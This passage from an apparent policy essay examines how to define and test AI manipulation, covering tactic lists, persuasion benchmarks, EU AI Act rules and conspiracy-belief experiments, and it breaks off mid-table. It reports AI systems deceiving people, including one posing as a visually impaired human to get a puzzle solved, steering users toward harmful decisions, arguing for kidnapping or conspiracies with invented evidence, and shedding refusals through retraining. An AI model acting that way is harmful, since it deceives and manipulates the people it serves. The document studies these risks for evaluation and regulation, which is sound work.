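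3. **It foresees that the remark will have this result.** A tester would need to know what the model predicts about her.
4. **The result benefits it.** A tester would need to know what its training rewarded.

A tester can determine from the transcript whether the first two conditions are met. The others depend on the model's picture of the world and on its objective, and a tester can't look up either one in a language model. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually help.

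Testers could also study behaviour alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest building on another definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its conduct if its actions had different effects. A tester could run the chatbot with simulated users who stay longer when it makes them feel guilty, then train it further with users who leave at once when it does. If the guilt trips stop, the chatbot was using them because they made users stay. If they continue, it probably picked up the habit from the novels and internet arguments in its training data. In either case, the first group of users hears the same hurtful things, which is a reason to doubt that a threshold should treat the two kinds of chatbot differently.

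Carroll and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to measure intent, but that a definition without it would count a system that once did something manipulative while trying out actions at random. The lenient version of the mechanism-based definition seems to deal with much of the problem of random actions by setting a minimum rate t. A guilt trip in one conversation out of ten thousand looks like an accident, while one in every three does not, whatever goes on inside the model.

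A court or regulator could also look for intent outside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the intention of the designer, of the product and of the user, as well as the foreseeable effect, which is closer to negligence. When a fraudster orders a model to manipulate someone, the fraudster supplies the intent. The difficult cases are those where nobody asked for manipulation. Some cases fall in between, where a person sets the goal and the model chooses the tactics. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites, gave chatbots hidden objectives without telling them which tactics to use, and they steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

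### El-Sayed and colleagues' map of mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, leave intent out of their definition of a manipulative output. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- it is likely to convince a user to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases (predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information;
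- it does so in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the user's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

The definition uses the word "likely" instead of requiring intent or success, so nobody has to show that the output changed a mind. It doesn't require covertness either, although the paper quotes Susser and colleagues' definition, which does. The paper also adopts the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it by stirring up an emotion the person is well aware of. The guilt trip, which is hard to explain as bypassing reason, belongs to the second kind.

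A rationally persuasive output meets the same first condition by using facts and sound reasons that suit the listener. If a model overwhelms someone with technical terms they cannot follow, El-Sayed and colleagues regard that as manipulation presented as argument. They see emotion as compatible with reason, since a good decision often takes relevant feelings into account.

They then map six mechanisms (psychological routes by which a model can persuade) and the model features that contribute to each. They collected these from published research and from workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy and neuroscience, and kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion.

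| Mechanism | Model features that contribute to it | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable replies whatever the context; realistic synthetic content without a label; misrepresenting its identity; false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Pressure to conform; stirring up negative emotions; gaslighting; setting "us" against "them"; scapegoating; threats; unfounded guarantees and promises of reward | Higher |
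| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Speaking as "I"; a human name or role; simulated feelings; tone of voice; for avatars and robots, a face, gaze, expression, touch and gesture | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; claiming shared interests; mirroring the user; praise and flattery; sycophancy; statements about their relationship | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring on a first figure; defaults; decoy options; framing as gain or loss; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
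| Personalisation | Remembering the user; adapting to their preferences, views, mood or psychological profile; using identifying information | Lower |

Deception ranks high because it always bypasses the person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a model that told someone it was a visually impaired human so that he would solve an anti-robot puzzle for it. Gaslighting harms people's autonomy and makes their next decision more likely to be a bad one.

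The intermediate mechanisms, such as trust, rapport and the framing of choices, can serve honest or dishonest ends. People more readily accept both good and bad arguments from someone they trust. Rapport with a machine carries an extra risk, because the model has no feelings to share and a claim of closeness may create a false belief. Choices also have to be presented somehow, and the presentation can affect how people respond. For example, patients respond differently when a surgeon gives a survival rate than when the surgeon gives the equivalent death rate.

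Personalisation comes last because it can be part of good reasoning. A model that recommends the train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its low emissions gives each a relevant reason. Personalisation becomes worrying in combination with other tactics, as when a model detects that a user is anxious and then uses fear to persuade her.

The ranking reflects how likely each mechanism is to cause process harm, which El-Sayed and colleagues think they can judge without knowing the context. They call it "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which mitigations to develop first. A developer using it to define T might include only the two highest groups, but that would exclude cherry-picking. The chatbot in the opening comparison ruined its savers with accurate but incomplete facts. If it lacked the missing facts, it resembles the person who served a nutritious meal to an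 allergic child, and the mechanism-based definition doesn't cover it. If it had the facts and left them out, it was cherry-picking, which the narrower T would also miss.

### From a named tactic to a remedy

Once a developer has named a tactic, it can try to make its model use that tactic less. El-Sayed and colleagues begin with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a particular behaviour, for example by repeatedly pushing a model to gaslight them. The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to use the listed tactics, or to answer as a neutral reporter. These instructions can fail unpredictably, for reasons that are hard to find.

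A more robust method is to train a classifier, a program that labels text as manipulative or not. Developers typically train it on 100 to 10,000 labelled examples. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A developer can use the classifier to block manipulative replies before the user sees them, or to penalize the model for them during training so that it learns to avoid the tactic.

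Training on human ratings is less dependable here. Raters may not notice a tactic that works without their awareness, and they may even reward it, since people enjoy flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that other AI models could help raters by criticising a reply or debating it. They also note a conjecture, the "Waluigi effect", that training a model to avoid a behaviour may make it easier to prompt the model into that behaviour, though they don't know to what extent this happens.

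A measurement of D gives engineers much less to work with. If a model shifts opinions by 13 points, they can make it less persuasive in general, but that would also make it a worse tutor. They could instead limit the speed and length of its replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but the limits would also apply to users who wanted a long answer about their mortgage.

### Why conduct might be enough

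The moral argument for counting tactics is that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or helps them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The friend was probably right to do so, but an honest way would have been better. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, there would be nothing to regret in this case. One common explanation is that a manipulator treats the other person as a device to operate instead of someone to reason with, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

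Some philosophers dispute the moral argument. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't typically bad, since people constantly use small manipulations to put one another at ease. An act can also be wrong without being severely dangerous, so the argument supports a rule of conduct for every model better than it supports a threshold that singles out a few.

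The practical arguments matter more for setting thresholds. A tester can check a model's writing for manipulative tactics before anyone outside the company has used the model, including on subjects that would be unethical to test on volunteers. The result also does not depend on who is recruited for an experiment. A frightening message that leaves a hundred healthy volunteers unmoved may still work on someone lonely or in debt, and an experiment of ordinary size will include few of the people fraudsters target.

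People may also agree more easily on tactics than on outcomes. Two people who vote differently can still agree that a chatbot should not make users doubt their own memory. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that there is widespread consensus against manipulative processes, whereas people often dispute whether an outcome is harmful. Carroll and colleagues describe this problem with news feeds. To decide whether a feed has harmed someone's opinions, a researcher has to estimate how those opinions would have developed without it, and an estimate that they would have moved left or right is itself political.

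Finally, the mechanism-based definition leaves honest persuasion alone, so a developer could release the chatbot that explained fees accurately without special safeguards.

### Two ways of scoring conduct

Website designers use tricks known as "dark patterns", such as making a subscription easy to start but hard to cancel. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, tests chatbots for similar tricks, using 660 prompts that cover six kinds of conduct: favouring the developer's own products, trying to keep the user talking, sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and quietly changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase it. Language models then label the replies. Among models from five companies, the researchers found some that favoured their developers' products and some that communicated untruthfully.

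*DarkBench* has no human participants, so it measures tactics but not changes in belief. It defines tactics broadly, and some of what it tests, such as posing as a devoted friend to keep a user talking, looks like manipulation on several of the accounts above. It also tests for harmful content, a separate problem, since a model can give dangerous instructions to someone who asked for them without manipulating anyone. A developer who based a threshold on the overall score would be combining several different faults.

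The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures a model's willingness to persuade. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) argue that success at persuading is the wrong measure for the worst topics, such as recruitment into terrorism, where even a tiny success rate could cause serious harm.

The test uses three models. The model being tested is given a statement and told to persuade the user of it. A second plays the user, who starts with an assigned belief, and replies over several turns. The third judges whether the first model's messages contain an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements fall into six categories: facts ("Light travels faster than sound"), harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie"), controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and plainly harmful acts, such as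 abducting people for ransom.

In August 2025, every model would argue for the harmless statements, and many would argue for the harmful ones. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the time on these topics, but almost never after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test that February on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the plainly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended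 on it, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 75%. Its rate was about 90% when its reasoning setting was low and about 25% when it was high. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings.

These results show that developers can train a model to refuse, and that a later release can stop refusing. They have a serious weakness as a basis for a threshold, because a rate that falls from 90% to 25% with a change of setting depends heavily on how a tester runs the model. GPT-4o's retraining also suggests that someone who stole a model's weights could easily remove its tendency to refuse, so a low score is evidence only about the product as sold.

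The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures a model's willingness to argue for a harmful aim, which is neither T nor D. A calm, well-organised argument for a kidnapping would count as a harmful attempt, but shaming a user into preferring cake would not, because the topic is harmless. The test comes closer to measuring H, the harm, since the researchers choose topics on which success would be terrible and then check whether the model tries. A developer could use it to decide what a model should refuse, but not to find out whether the model uses manipulative tactics or whether anyone would be convinced.

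### Incomplete lists, innocent cues and divided judges

El-Sayed and colleagues call their list a starting point, and some gaps in it may be hard to fill. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may learn strategies its own designers do not understand, and that its planning may not look like planning to influence a mind even when it does influence one. A tester checking only for listed tactics would miss these cases. The most direct solution is to keep measuring D alongside T and to investigate any model that changes many minds without using a known tactic.

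A deeper worry is that nobody can define manipulation precisely enough to produce a complete list of tactics. Cohen thinks that manipulation has no sharp boundary and that cases only resemble clear examples of it to varying degrees. But a threshold may not need to cover the whole concept. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also doubts that a precise definition is possible, argues that an approximate one is enough to pick out the forms a government should regulate. By the same reasoning, a developer could act on gaslighting and invented deadlines even if philosophers still disagree about whether nagging is manipulation.

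The second objection is that the same cue can be innocent. "You could die if you wait" is sound advice to someone with crushing chest pain but manipulative when said to someone with a mild headache. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which excludes truthful health warnings, but a judge needs the medical facts as well as the words to apply that definition. Similarly, making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. True statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep another person off a flight by telling them about real, recent plane crashes.

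Some listed features are hard to avoid. Any answer that compares two funds has to mention one first, and the first figure may serve as an anchor. Defenders of subtle steering sometimes conclude that there's nothing wrong with choosing the order for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. The push is wrong even though some contact is unavoidable. The reply is convincing when applied to people, but it brings back the question of intent, because it distinguishes the man from the other passengers by what he was trying to do.

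Judges will therefore disagree, and how much they disagree can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose two people each read the same 100 replies and each mark 15 as manipulative, but only 8 of the marked replies are the same. They agree on those 8 and on the 78 that neither marked, which is 86% agreement. Much of that would happen by chance, because most replies are harmless. Two judges who each marked 15 replies at random would agree

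0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved:

(0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.45

Suppose the threshold t is 10%. The model scores 8% and passes if a reply counts only when both judges mark it, but it scores 22% and fails if one judge is enough. Using a language model as the only judge hides the disagreement without settling it, because another model, or the same model with reworded instructions, might mark different replies.

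Judges agree more when a cue is narrow. They will rarely disagree about whether a reply "states a deadline that does not exist", provided they can check the deadline. But that cue would miss a model that keeps mentioning how fast prices are rising, which might rush just as many savers into a decision.

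## Definitions that require technique, effect and harm together

Disagreements over what counts as a guilt trip matter less if a guilt trip alone does not make a system dangerous. Under the combined definition, a manipulative technique must change what someone does, and that change must cause severe harm, so most borderline remarks do not qualify however the judges label them. The European Union has put a definition of this kind into law in Article 5 of its AI Act, where the first two banned practices concern manipulation.

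### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that market or use an AI system. The European Commission explains how it reads each clause in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

| Words of the Act | The Commission's reading | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | At least one of the three kinds of technique | T |
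| "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" | A substantial influence on behaviour, whether aimed at or likely | D |
| "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | A substantially reduced ability to decide with knowledge of the options, risks and benefits | Links T to D |
| "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm | Serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm | H |

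The Commission requires a technique, distorted behaviour and harm together, with a plausible causal link from each to the next. This is the combined definition, except that the harm need only be reasonably likely.

The simplest subliminal technique is an image flashed too briefly to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique is one that is designed to, or objectively aims to, influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. No person has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them. The Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was likely. A chatbot that makes up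 a fact by accident may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health and elections.

The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a guilt trip could count even when the victim recognises it. On this point the law is closer to the account of manipulation as pressure than to Susser and colleagues' account of it as hidden influence, although the Commission describes the influence it means as "primarily covert".

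The Commission borrows its test for effect from consumer law, under which an authority must show that a sales practice was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. It does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour. The test isn't statistical, so a regulator applying the AI Act would reason about how a typical person would respond, and would not need an experiment showing that opinions moved 12 points. If the system tailors its messages to individuals, the regulator may consider a particular person instead.

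The Commission writes that the effects "do not need to have fully materialised", but a court may reject this reading. The Act refers to techniques "thereby causing" people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which suggests that somebody must have taken one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. On either reading the result has to be a decision or some other behaviour, so a change of opinion that leads nobody to act would probably not be enough. Most AI persuasion experiments have measured changes of that kind.

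The Commission excludes cases where the only harm is bruises or temporary discomfort, but includes those where a chatbot encourages self-harm. For cases in between, it considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. It also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it.

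### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", whatever technique they use. The prohibition applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. No proof is needed that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats that ability as already reduced.

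One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers a child digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory loans, much like the bank that Susser and colleagues imagined. These advertisements might contain no lies, guilt trips or false deadlines, so a tester who checked only their wording would probably pass them.

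The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, since anyone can be lonely, and the Commission leaves its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a). A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely woman talking by calling her heartless would therefore be banned only if it met the conditions of that article. The Commission gives the example of a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, a dependence the Commission thinks could lead to suicidal behaviour.

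### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Commission says lawful persuasion may appeal to "reason and emotions" as long as it is open about the system's aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it and choose freely. For example, a company is persuading if it reads customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulating if it reads them secretly to offer a more expensive product when they are most likely to buy.

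Whether a technique counts as manipulative can depend on consent. The Commission says a language-learning app that uses subliminal methods is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. This is inconvenient for developers who score transcripts, because two identical lessons could receive different labels depending on what the learner agreed to beforehand.

The Commission also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion benefits both sides. This is a less useful sign, because a salesman who honestly persuades a customer to buy an overpriced kettle has not manipulated her, even though he benefits more than she does.

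Some manipulative influence is lawful under Article 5. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from bad habits such as smoking. Users who follow its advice feel some temporary discomfort and stress, but their health benefits. T and D are present and H is not, so the ban does not apply. The sister who lied about the scan to make her brother give up smoking would be in a similar position if she were an AI system. The Commission takes the same view of security training that sends employees fake phishing messages to teach them caution.

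### The Code of Practice definition

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), uses a different definition. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual, whether the targets are whole populations or a few people with important decisions to make.

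This definition requires an effect, and a change of belief is enough. It doesn't clearly require a manipulative technique, because its list of means includes persuasion. Samwald and colleagues mention influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but only as a case of particular concern. A strict reader could still find a version of the technique requirement in the word "distortion", which suggests something worse than a change of mind. If a model gave millions of people accurate information about a vaccine and they changed their minds, few would say that it had distorted their beliefs. However, the definition doesn't specify what makes an influence distorting.

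The definition also sets no minimum level of harm. It refers only to the possibility that such capabilities could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of harm at a later stage.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (T) | Required | Replaced by exploiting a vulnerability | Not clearly required; persuasion can be enough |
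| Effect (D) | Behaviour distorted, as an aim or a likely effect | The same, without proof of impaired decision-making | Behaviour or beliefs distorted |
| Harm (H) | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely | The same | No minimum; estimated separately |
| Scale | Helps to show that harm is significant | The same | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

For most risks, the Code lets a developer use another criterion if measurable capability tiers are unsuitable. Samwald and colleagues do not allow this for the four listed risks, so every signatory to the chapter has committed to measurable tiers for manipulation, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

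### What is in force in late 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU has since amended the Act to ban two more practices from 2 December 2026, neither of which concerns manipulation.

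The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the EU's AI Office can enforce those duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. A developer that releases a frontier model in Europe this autumn faces a ban that applies only where there is T, D and likely H. If it has signed the safety chapter, it also has to assess a risk defined mainly by D and scale.

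### Do these texts define manipulation by its outcomes?

Akbulut and colleagues write that the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". This is true of the Act in one respect, since manipulation breaches Article 5 only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. But Article 5(1)(a) equally requires a prohibited technique. It does not apply to a chatbot that honestly recommends a fund, even if the fund collapses and users suffer significant harm. The Commission says that the primary focus of this ban is "the nature of the techniques", and that the second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), focuses on protecting vulnerable people.

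The description fits the Code less well, because the outcome in the Code's definition is a distortion of behaviour or belief, which can occur without any outcome harm. The definition would cover a campaign that distorted the beliefs of half a country, even if no one had yet shown that the country was worse off.

Their case for also measuring manipulative conduct holds even if the Act gives techniques as much weight as harm. They argue that before release a developer can reliably observe mainly what the model does, and that a test should pick up harms too small for the Act to cover.

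### What an extra condition does

Each condition added to a definition can only narrow it, so a definition that requires technique, effect and harm covers fewer cases than one that requires only technique and effect. The extra condition excludes some harmless systems that would otherwise be false alarms, but it may also exclude some dangerous ones.

Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 chatbots, of which 100 are dangerous. It has one test each for technique, effect and harm. Each test catches 90% of the dangerous chatbots and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, and the tests make their mistakes independently.

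| Tests a chatbot must fail | Dangerous chatbots caught | Dangerous chatbots missed | Harmless chatbots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 10 | 180 |
| Two | 81 | 19 | 36 |
| All three | 73 | 27 | 7 |

Using three tests instead of one wrongly flags 173 fewer harmless chatbots but misses 17 more dangerous ones. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous chatbot is less than about ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one. In practice, the tests would make some of the same mistakes. A harmless chatbot with an unusually dramatic style might fail all three, so the extra tests would clear fewer harmless chatbots than the table shows. They would probably miss fewer dangerous ones too.

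The example depends on everyone knowing which 100 chatbots are dangerous. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself would count the smoking chatbot as a miss, but someone who cares only about harm would say the Act was right to leave it alone.

### Cases that slip through

The Act can cover failed attempts at manipulation, because an aim to distort behaviour satisfies the second condition and likely significant harm satisfies the third. A company therefore can't defend a fraudulent investment chatbot by showing that the first ten people it frightened kept their money. The Act doesn't cover a system that attempts manipulation but does it too poorly to be likely to cause significant harm. That limit may be sensible for a ban, but it is less reassuring for a developer, since the next version of the model may be better at manipulation.

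Honest persuasion with terrible results falls outside Article 5(1)(a) because it uses no manipulative or deceptive technique. The chatbot that ruined savers with accurate but incomplete facts is harder to classify. The Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts a consumer's decision. A chatbot that left out the risks of a fund in order to sell it might therefore be using a deceptive technique, though probably not if it had no information about those risks.

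The largest gap in these definitions is harm that is small for each person but affects many people. If a chatbot used false urgency to sell two million people a useless €15 subscription, they would lose €30 million in total, as much as 300 people losing €100,000 each, but no single buyer would be much worse off. The Commission lists the number of people affected among the factors that can make harm significant, but it also writes that the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". An authority that took the second statement literally would treat the subscriptions as outside the ban.

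Elections raise the same problem. If a chatbot tricks a voter into changing her vote, she has not lost money or fallen ill, and the Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that may accompany harm to individuals. The Code suits this case better because it explicitly covers large populations and democratic processes.

### Why harm is hard to check before release

To forecast harm, a developer has to multiply several quantities, and it can measure only some of them:

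people harmed = users × share who meet a manipulative tactic × share of those who act on it × share of those who suffer significant harm

If a chatbot has 10 million users and 1% of them meet a manipulative tactic, that is 100,000 people. If 2% of those act on it, that is 2,000 people, and if 5% of those come to significant harm, that is 100. A developer can estimate the first rate from test conversations and the second from experiments with volunteers, though imperfectly. To estimate the rate of harm, it needs to know what happens to people afterwards in their own lives. If that rate is 0.5%, the chatbot harms 10 people, and if it is 50%, it harms 1,000. An experiment can't ethically narrow that range, because its participants would have to risk the harm.

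The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up and not be immediately apparent. A test lasting a few weeks would miss dependence that took a year to develop. The result also depends on who the users are, which a developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance.

The Code eases this difficulty by allowing rough estimates. A developer may describe a risk as "moderate", or as an unlikely event with a high impact, without giving a number. This makes the duty possible to fulfil, but two careful developers could reach different verdicts from the same test results.

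### A narrow ban and an early warning

Defenders of the Act can reply that a prohibition should be hard to trigger. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Without the harm condition, the ban could prohibit the smoking chatbot and the phishing exercise, and without the technique condition it could prohibit honest advertising that left some customers much poorer.

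Other laws also cover much of what the Act leaves out, so a regulator can decide that a case falls outside Article 5 without declaring it acceptable. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive sales practices and does not require significant harm, so it could apply to the €15 subscriptions. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using dark patterns.

This defence is strong for a ban, but it depends on how much harm false alarms and misses each do. A regulator has good reason to accept some extra misses when a false alarm can cost a company 7% of its turnover. If a false alarm instead leads to a closer look and a plan, as with Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the same reasoning favours fewer conditions. Missing a model that could swindle people on a huge scale may also do far more than ten times the harm of a few weeks of unnecessary testing.

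The Act can stop a company from selling a dangerous system before anyone is hurt, but only if the system "deploys" the technique. Article 5 would therefore not apply to a model that is skilled at manipulation but has learned to refuse, whereas a capability threshold has to cover such a model.

A developer could still keep technique, effect and harm together by putting some of them into the scenario instead of the test. Suppose the danger is a fraudster who uses the model to steal people's pensions. The fraudster supplies the manipulative instructions and the harmful aim, so the developer can take technique and harm as given and measure how many more people give in than would to the fraudster alone. The Code permits something like this, since developers following it write risk scenarios and estimate harm but define the tiers themselves by capability. Google DeepMind, whose own level refers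 to severe harm, also begins from scenarios.

Definitions that require technique, effect and harm together work less well when nobody asks for the manipulation. If a companion chatbot starts shaming its users without being asked to, no fraudster has supplied the technique or chosen the harm. The developer has to find out how often the model shames users and guess how this affects people who hear it every night.

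## When the same ability corrects false beliefs

The belief-change definition measures how far a belief moves, regardless of direction. Suppose a chatbot explains to a man why the moon landings were real, and his belief that they were faked falls from 80 to 65 on a 100-point scale. If nothing else would have changed his mind, D is 15 points. Suppose it then tells his neighbour that the landings were faked, and her belief rises from 50 to 65. D is also 15 points. A developer with a threshold of 10 points would have to call the model dangerous based on either conversation alone.

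That looks like a good reason to reject the definition, since few people want a safety policy that restricts a model for helping someone believe true things. The problem is also practical, because chatbots are unusually good at persuading people to give up false beliefs.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists used to think that evidence has little effect on people who believe in conspiracy theories, because the beliefs satisfy needs such as a wish for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had simply never heard good enough counterarguments. They ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans, which worked as follows:

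1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, condensed the theory into one sentence. The participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who gave it at least 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a conversation in which the model knew their reasons and their rating and tried to argue them out of the theory. The rest talked to it about a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.
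4. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the comparison group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is about a fifth of believers' starting level. The Conversation's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theory rabbit holes?* reported this drop as 20% of participants changing their minds, which is a different claim. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group.

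So most believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, and added that the longings that drew people to the theories probably remained.

The change lasted, however. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. Even if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The shifts in policy opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared after five to ten months, though the subjects and the intervals differ too much for a direct comparison. This durability is a further problem for the belief-change definition, because a developer who tried to spare harmless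 persuasion by counting only changes that last two months would still flag the debunker.

The model's arguments also appeared to be accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of conversations on the main topics as true and one as misleading. A few participants, 1.2%, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not significantly reduce their belief, and its effect on them differed significantly from its effect on everyone else. That is encouraging, but it concerns only a couple of dozen people, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large change in either direction.

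### Why the debunking worked

A debunking chatbot could succeed for reasons that have little to do with evidence. People might defer to it because it seems neutral, warm to it because it listens politely, or give up because it produces so much text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
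|---|---|
| Nothing (the original method) | 10.9 |
| Told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as possible, which halved the number of words | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the model denied the theory and then used analogies and emotional appeals. It appealed to sympathy for people caught up in the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks, in 91% of its opening messages. In a second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, one tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Facts seem to matter in the same way for political persuasion.

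The experiment could detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so politeness or length may still have a smaller effect. Costello and colleagues also note that their instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, cited sources and precise claims, so they cannot say which mattered most.

These results suggest that most of the effect was rational persuasion, so a tester who looked for manipulative tactics would probably pass the model. A tester using only D would have no grounds to pass it. The model told to inform, not persuade, is an especially hard case for the belief-change definition, because it did roughly what people want from an encyclopaedia and still lowered belief as much as the model told to persuade.

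### Turning the ability round

A defender of the belief-change definition can answer that a threshold concerns what a model is able to do, and that a helpful use can reveal an ability to do harm. A model that can argue a believer out of a conspiracy theory may be able to argue someone else into it. In 2024 Costello and colleagues warned that this was possible, and called it a key open question whether AI is more persuasive when arguing for true conclusions or false ones.

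*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued against the theory or one that argued for it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

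The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as little as possible, and the second used the ordinary version. With both, the average effect was about as large in one direction as in the other. The ordinary safeguards, in other words, made little difference. In the fourth experiment the researchers tried newer models, with their developers' safeguards in place. Three of them gave these results:

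| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
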